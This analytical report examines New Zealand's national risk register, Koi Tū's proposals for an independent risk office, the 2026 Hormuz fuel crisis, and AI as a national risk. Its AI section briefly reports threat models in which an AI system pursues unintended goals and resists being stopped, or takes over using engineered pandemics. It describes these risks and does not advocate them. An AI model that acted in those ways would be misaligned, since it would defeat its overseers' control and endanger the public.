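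They wanted the new body to rank risks by average yearly loss. Figures in the 2025 briefing show the effect. An extreme pandemic might come once in 200 years and kill 375,000 to 450,000 New Zealanders if nobody acted to limit it, an average of roughly 1,900 to 2,250 deaths a year. A milder one, about once in 25 years, might kill 15,000 to 27,000, or 600 to 1,080 a year. The 1-in-500-year tsunami averages 66 deaths a year. By this measure, the rarer pandemic deserves more attention than the common one, and both deserve far more than the tsunami, unless protection against tsunamis is very cheap.

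But the largest results in such a ranking depend on the least certain inputs. If the extreme pandemic came once in 1,000 years, its average toll would fall to about 400 deaths a year, below that of the milder pandemic. The House of Lords committee similarly complained that Britain's scores for likelihood and impact could create false confidence. This uncertainty is a reason to publish ranges and explain the reasoning behind them, so that outsiders can dispute the inputs, rather than a reason to withhold ratings altogether.

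The Lords committee heard 85 witnesses and found Britain's risk system needlessly secretive, biased against rare but severe risks and poor at handling risks that cascade. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, with an auditing function, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, and a dedicated parliamentary committee to scrutinise the office's plans. This design would keep the planners inside government, where they can influence departments, and rely on Parliament for outside pressure. Koi Tū's designs start instead with an independent assessor. New Zealand now has roughly the part of the British design that sits inside government, but not the dedicated committee.

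The DPMC arrangement also deals poorly with dangers that begin abroad. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) praised the draft of the hazards briefing for its long view but objected that it left out global catastrophic risks. The final version does discuss an eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815, which caused famine in many parts of the world. Nuclear war remains a gap, as PHCC has pointed out. The register's entry on armed conflict focuses on wars that New Zealand decides to send forces to, so a nuclear exchange between other countries would count at most as a cause of "major trade disruption".

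### The Hormuz fuel crisis

The 2026 fuel crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, tested these arrangements. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, published in May 2026, Boyd said that he and his colleagues had written about the country's fuel vulnerability in 2023 and that the foreign ministry had modelled "this exact scenario" in July 2025. He blamed institutions rather than a lack of foresight, and complained that New Zealand had no "living public risk register".

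A public register did exist, so that last complaint is too strong if it means there was none. The 2024 list had an entry for a commodity or energy price shock. The 2025 version dropped it, but still mentioned liquid fuel under energy infrastructure and the loss of critical imports under trade disruption, with armed conflict as a possible cause. However, the public could not see the assessment behind those entries.

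If Boyd is right about the foreign ministry's modelling, the crisis supports only part of Koi Tū's case. An independent risk office could have published such an analysis in 2025, and members of Parliament could have asked ministers how much diesel the country held, but the office could not have bought any itself. Officials had identified the danger, and the harder task was to turn the warning into a decision about diesel stocks.

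To address this, Boyd and Wilson now propose a National Vulnerability Register that starts from what the country depends on instead of what might go wrong. A farm without diesel cannot harvest, whether the cause is a blocked strait, a distant war or a cyberattack, so it makes sense to record the dependence once. They also want a National Mitigation Register that lists what each remedy would involve and cost. For fuel, their 2025 article suggests minimum reserves for farming and transport, and biofuel made from canola, tallow or wood. Bechtel and Mannino's survey suggests that costed remedies might also win more public support. However, Boyd and Wilson had wanted a parliamentary commissioner for years, and the crisis is not independent evidence that one would have secured the fuel.

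### Objections

Officials have good reason to keep some material secret. A public account of exactly how to disable the power grid would help an attacker, and a frank assessment of another country's spying could damage relations with that country. Boyd and Wilson accept this and would remove the most sensitive passages, but presume that the rest should be open. The concern applies little to most of the register, since 14 of its 25 entries are hazards that involve no adversary. It applies more to a vulnerability register, which would list the weak points of critical systems in one place. The detailed version would probably have to stay restricted, with a public summary. The Lords committee worked this way when it read the restricted British assessment, used it to check its conclusions and published a report that revealed none of the assessment's contents.

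Openness might also alarm the public. The hazards briefing reports that roughly half of New Zealanders already feel anxious about storms and earthquakes and that most want to know more about hazards. PHCC found majority support across the political spectrum for government leadership on catastrophic risks. Neither result shows how people would react to an official estimate that their town might flood, which could lower the value of some homes. The briefing argues that withholding hazard information from property files leaves the danger in place and raises the eventual cost. I find that persuasive for floods, where an owner can move or build differently, but less so for risks that a household can do almost nothing about.

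Putting the risk office inside the Auditor-General's office creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a dam failed after the office had rated the danger as low and the responsible agency had relied on that rating to spend little on inspections. The Auditor-General would then have to judge an agency that had followed the Auditor-General's own advice. The conflict could be smaller if the office only checked other people's assessments, but Koi Tū wanted it to maintain the register as well. The Auditor-General has shown no eagerness for the job. In the 2022 report, the Auditor-General listed Koi Tū's idea of an apolitical body among several others, didn't mention where Koi Tū wanted to put it, and said that such choices were for the government. The Auditor-General asked for more transparency about risk and for regular assurance to Parliament that agencies were ready. Koi Tū's 2023 version avoids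 the conflict because a separate unit would write the assessments, leaving the Auditor-General free to audit what agencies did about them.

A government could still ignore a separate unit. Boyd and Wilson concede that this seems to happen to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, and that a new government can abolish bodies it finds inconvenient. They would protect a commissioner with guaranteed funding and reporting duties set in law. They also call transparency a "commitment device" because, they argue, a government must either address a published risk or openly accept it. In practice, a government can also ignore the risk, as the unheeded disaster reviews that Tombs and colleagues studied show.

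Giving the unit a budget for flood walls or fuel stocks would solve this, but it would let unelected experts make political choices about spending that belong to ministers. A more modest option would be to require ministers by law to answer each major assessment within a fixed time. This would turn Gluckman's standard for rejecting expert advice into a rule. Britain has required quarterly reports to a select committee on the government's progress in carrying out recommendations about COVID-19 risk management. Ministers could still refuse to spend the money, but they would have to put their refusal on record before a disaster.

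## Artificial intelligence and other new technologies as national risks

Officials can describe a flood or a fuel shortage from experience. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to put on a risk register because it might cause disasters itself and might also make a country less able to cope with ordinary ones. Koi Tū has written mainly about this loss of resilience, and little about AI as a direct cause of catastrophe.

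### What Koi Tū wrote in 2020

In the closing paper of *The Future is Now*, Gluckman and Bardsley named AI only three times in 22 pages. They wrote that New Zealand was behind many other countries in thinking through the problems AI would bring, and too often looked only at productivity and "the excitement of innovation". They objected to the neglect of other consequences, not to the pursuit of productivity, since they also complained that many local firms lagged in using digital tools to become more productive. They mentioned continuing work on the "digital world", but the series ended without a paper on it.

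The complaint about productivity still applies. The business ministry's *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (MBIE, 2025) is subtitled "Investing with confidence", and its stated subject is faster adoption by private firms. Lensen (2025), in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, placed the country among "the most relaxed nations" on AI regulation. Koi Tū's Hema Sridhar also joined the discussion of productivity, describing a "once-in-a-generation transformation" in an opening statement for the AI Forum's *New Zealand’s AI Productivity Report* (2025).

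Gluckman and Bardsley wrote much more about digital platforms than about AI. In their view, no single country could control the large platform companies any longer, and existing rules could not deal with private technologies that cross borders. They wanted global agreements that went far beyond the Christchurch Call, an initiative launched by New Zealand and France after the 2019 mosque shootings to curb terrorist content online, but they did not say what those agreements should contain. They were also wary of regulating misinformation, and cited a 2018 European Commission report that preferred media literacy, transparent sources and a variety of news outlets.

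Gluckman and Bardsley's strongest statement about technology is that "some see technological challenges to societal wellbeing" as an emerging existential threat. They cite a 2014 chapter by Nick Beckstead on managing existential risk from emerging technologies, and a World Economic Forum chapter on the fragmentation of the internet. These are very different dangers, because a divided internet would damage trade and cooperation but would not kill everyone. The phrase "some see" leaves it unclear whether Gluckman and Bardsley agreed. On the same page, they themselves call climate change arguably the most profound existential challenge humans have ever faced.

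### How technology could weaken the response to other disasters

The steps of Gluckman and Bardsley's argument about technology and resilience are scattered, but they fit together. Platforms profit from collecting personal data and targeting messages, while the news organisations that used to check facts lose income. False claims travel faster than corrections, so people stop agreeing on the facts. People who distrust the government are more open to conspiracy theories, which in turn undermine trust in science. Less trust weakens social cohesion, and with it the cooperation that lockdowns, evacuations and vaccination campaigns depend on.

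Suppose officials tell the 10,000 residents of a flood plain to leave, and 90% go. If false rumours cut that to 80%, the number who stay doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. AI makes this worse by making convincing falsehoods easy to produce. DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment warn in their 2025 hazards briefing that AI amplifies misinformation, which can disrupt an emergency response and endanger frontline workers.

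The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Distrust and belief in conspiracy theories go together, but either could cause the other. The 2020 paper's best example of distrust hampering a response is digital contact tracing. Gluckman and Bardsley noticed that people resisted government use of their data while giving it to Google and Uber every day. They blamed this resistance on the lack of independent oversight that might have reassured the public, and thought it had helped to delay effective tracing. The distrust in this example comes from weak oversight rather than misinformation. The anger over vaccine mandates was also a response to a government decision. After Cyclone Gabrielle, communities helped one another even though trust in institutions had been falling. The mechanism is plausible, but Koi Tū has not estimated how much harm it does.

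### Koi Tū's later statements

Koi Tū's staff have since used stronger language about AI. In Newshub's *New Zealanders warned they need 'transition plan'* (2023), Sridhar said there were "certainly some existential threats that we need to address". She spoke during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit, which New Zealand attended only as an observer because it had a caretaker government. The headline of Dunkley's article, *AI 'as dangerous as a nuclear bomb', says Peter Gluckman*, is stronger still, but comparing AI to a bomb does not explain how AI would do the damage.

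In Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework*, Gluckman said that a technology's "negative" side used to mean that it would produce a weapon and kill people, whereas now it means the effects on society, mental health and democracy. He is right that the list of harms has grown, but the older meaning still applies to a technology that could help somebody make a weapon.

Koi Tū has not followed these remarks with a study of AI as a national risk. Its *Publications* lists five commentaries as recent, dated 2020 to 2025, and none has AI in its title or summary. Gluckman's *Science must adapt to a changing world* is concerned with how AI, geopolitics and private money are changing scientific research. Koi Tū's description of its own work names misinformation and declining trust as the context for that work and does not mention AI.

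### The International Science Council's checklist

The International Science Council, not Koi Tū, published the most detailed work on AI by Koi Tū's staff. Gluckman, as the Council's president, and Sridhar drafted *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023). After consulting experts and policymakers, they revised it as *A guide for policy-makers* (2024). Koi Tū publicised both documents.

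The Council wanted to bridge the gap between broad principles, such as fairness, and actual rules. Its guide is a long checklist of questions in five groups:

- wellbeing, which covers individuals, society and civic life
- trade and the economy
- the environment
- geopolitics
- the technology itself, including its data, model, tasks and degree of autonomy

The Council does not prioritise any question and asks users to consider all of them, even if they quickly dismiss some as irrelevant. In Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, Sridhar suggested repeating the assessment after a year or two to see which risks had materialised.

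Some people consulted suggested adding case studies, but the Council decided against it, partly because examples might narrow how people used the checklist. As an illustration, suppose a civil defence agency wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions during a cyclone. Under wellbeing, the agency would ask whether users understand the chatbot's limits, whether they might rely on it too much, and who is accountable if it tells a family to stay in a house that then floods. Under trade and the economy, the agency would ask what happens if the service fails mid-storm, and whether people without good internet access would be worse off.

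The environmental questions are about energy use and would probably not decide the matter. The geopolitical questions are more serious, because the agency might depend on a foreign company, or a hostile group might use the system to spread false warnings. The technical questions are whether the chatbot has current data on rivers and roads, whether anyone has a method for testing its answers, and whether a person can step in.

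The agency would get some sensible conditions from the checklist, such as a human check on evacuation advice and a phone line and radio broadcasts as a backup. But it would not learn whether to go ahead, because the checklist has no scores or weights. Sridhar described it as adding "a layer of objectiveness", but two careful officials could answer every question the same way and still disagree about whether to use the chatbot.

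The checklist also works better for a product that somebody is deciding whether to adopt than for a danger from abroad. It includes questions about military uses, autonomy and sudden jumps in capability, but New Zealand does not decide whether an American or Chinese company trains a more powerful model, and criminals who use one will not follow the checklist. On the gravest harms, the Council says only that some could be "existential in magnitude" and that expert concern justifies some precaution. It consulted Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others, so it probably chose to be brief on the subject.

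### AI as a direct cause of catastrophe

AI could also cause a catastrophe without first eroding trust. It could help attackers shut down a power grid or design a pathogen. Developers could lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend and resists attempts to stop it.

New Zealand writers had raised such dangers before Koi Tū opened. *Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, in the journal Policy Quarterly, described risks ranging from economic to existential. In 2023 Nick Wilson, Matt Boyd and colleagues, writing for PHCC, reported the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's ranking of existential risks. He put out-of-control AI first, followed by engineered pandemics, and then nuclear war, climate change and ecological degradation at similar levels. Ord estimated the total existential risk this century at about one in six, which Wilson and colleagues called extremely uncertain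 and possibly too low.

Wilson, Kerr and Boyd raised the same concern in *New government document on hazards*, their response to the draft of the government's hazards briefing. They welcomed the briefing's emphasis on prevention but listed AI first among four major omissions. The dangers they mentioned were cyberattacks, robot armies, interference with the control of nuclear weapons, and an AI takeover using several engineered pandemics at once. They also wanted more resilience against AI-generated misinformation, which is Koi Tū's main worry.

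Koi Tū's case for ranking AI high among national risks rests largely on expert opinion. It cites forecasts in which some groups of experts rated AI catastrophes as more likely than other major kinds, and a call for action that more than 350 AI experts supported. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, as there is for tsunamis, which geologists can date from the sediment they left. Any precise ranking is therefore doubtful, but the missing record is not evidence that the danger is small, because a new technology would lack one whether it was safe or not.

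### AI in the official risk documents

The 2025 register includes AI under "technological disruption", together with autonomous systems, biotechnologies and quantum technologies, and does not give it a separate entry. The entry covers both direct and indirect harm, including automated cyberattacks, disinformation and the malicious use of biotechnology. Its examples all involve people misusing technology. It does not mention loss of control, though the heading refers to "adoption or misuse" and could be read broadly enough to include it.

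Part of the problem is that the register divides risks into hazards and threats. DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment class disruption from AI as a threat. Serious, unintended damage by an AI system would fit better among the hazards. The briefing covers only hazards, so it leaves out AI catastrophes altogether. Wilson and colleagues had listed volcanic winter and AI among the omissions, and the final version added volcanic winter but not AI.

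The briefing discusses AI at some length as a tool for resilience. AI can detect tiny earthquakes that older systems miss, speed up tsunami forecasts and spot early signs of disease outbreaks. After a disaster, it can assess damage from satellite images and help rescuers pick out human voices under rubble. The briefing also warns that the world relies on Nvidia to design advanced chips, ASML to build the machines that make them, and TSMC to manufacture them. A failure at any of these companies would affect New Zealand, which cannot afford its own supply chain. Officials can fairly say that malicious threats belong in a different document, and they published a briefing on national security in 2023. Even so, the hazards briefing covers the uses of AI in a disaster far more fully than the ways AI might cause one.

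### Is the indirect account still enough?

A new technology can add to a country's losses directly, by causing a catastrophe, or indirectly, by weakening the trust and cooperation people need in other disasters. Suppose disasters kill an average of 1,000 New Zealanders a year, and distrust makes each disaster 10% deadlier. The indirect effect is then 100 deaths a year. An AI catastrophe that killed 500,000 people, about a tenth of the population, would cause the same average loss if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. But a small chance of a direct catastrophe can matter as much as a steady loss of cooperation, and neither risk is a reason to ignore the other.

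Recent events have made it easier to take seriously the risk of direct harm from AI, which does not depend on the public believing false stories. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after a number of AI hacking incidents, heads of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow development. The incidents are evidence that AI can cause harm through computer networks, but they are much weaker evidence about engineered pandemics or a permanent loss of control.

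There is still a good case for concentrating on trust. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, reported that researchers in computing and law doubted that countries would agree on a global pact to restrain AI. They favoured a national AI office and clearer domestic rules, and pointed to existing harms, including deepfakes, discrimination and damage to public trust. A small country has more influence over these harms than over AI developers overseas. Cohesion would also help in some direct catastrophes, since stopping an engineered virus would again require people to stay at home.

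Koi Tū's account is no longer enough by itself, because neither public trust nor teaching children to recognise misinformation will fix a flaw in a water company's software or stop an attacker who has already broken in. Wilson and colleagues propose stronger protection against cyberattacks, the capacity to close the border quickly, sewage testing for new diseases, and protective equipment for the workers who maintain food and electricity supplies. The last three would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the case for them does not depend on forecasts about AI.

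Loss of control over AI is harder to address, because New Zealand can do little about it at home. Wilson and colleagues want the government to work with like-minded countries on treaties. In *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (*The Conversation*, 2026), Lensen, Plaut and colleagues raised the possibility of using the country's earlier diplomacy as a model. They cited a survey in which half of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI's implications for misinformation, privacy and misuse.
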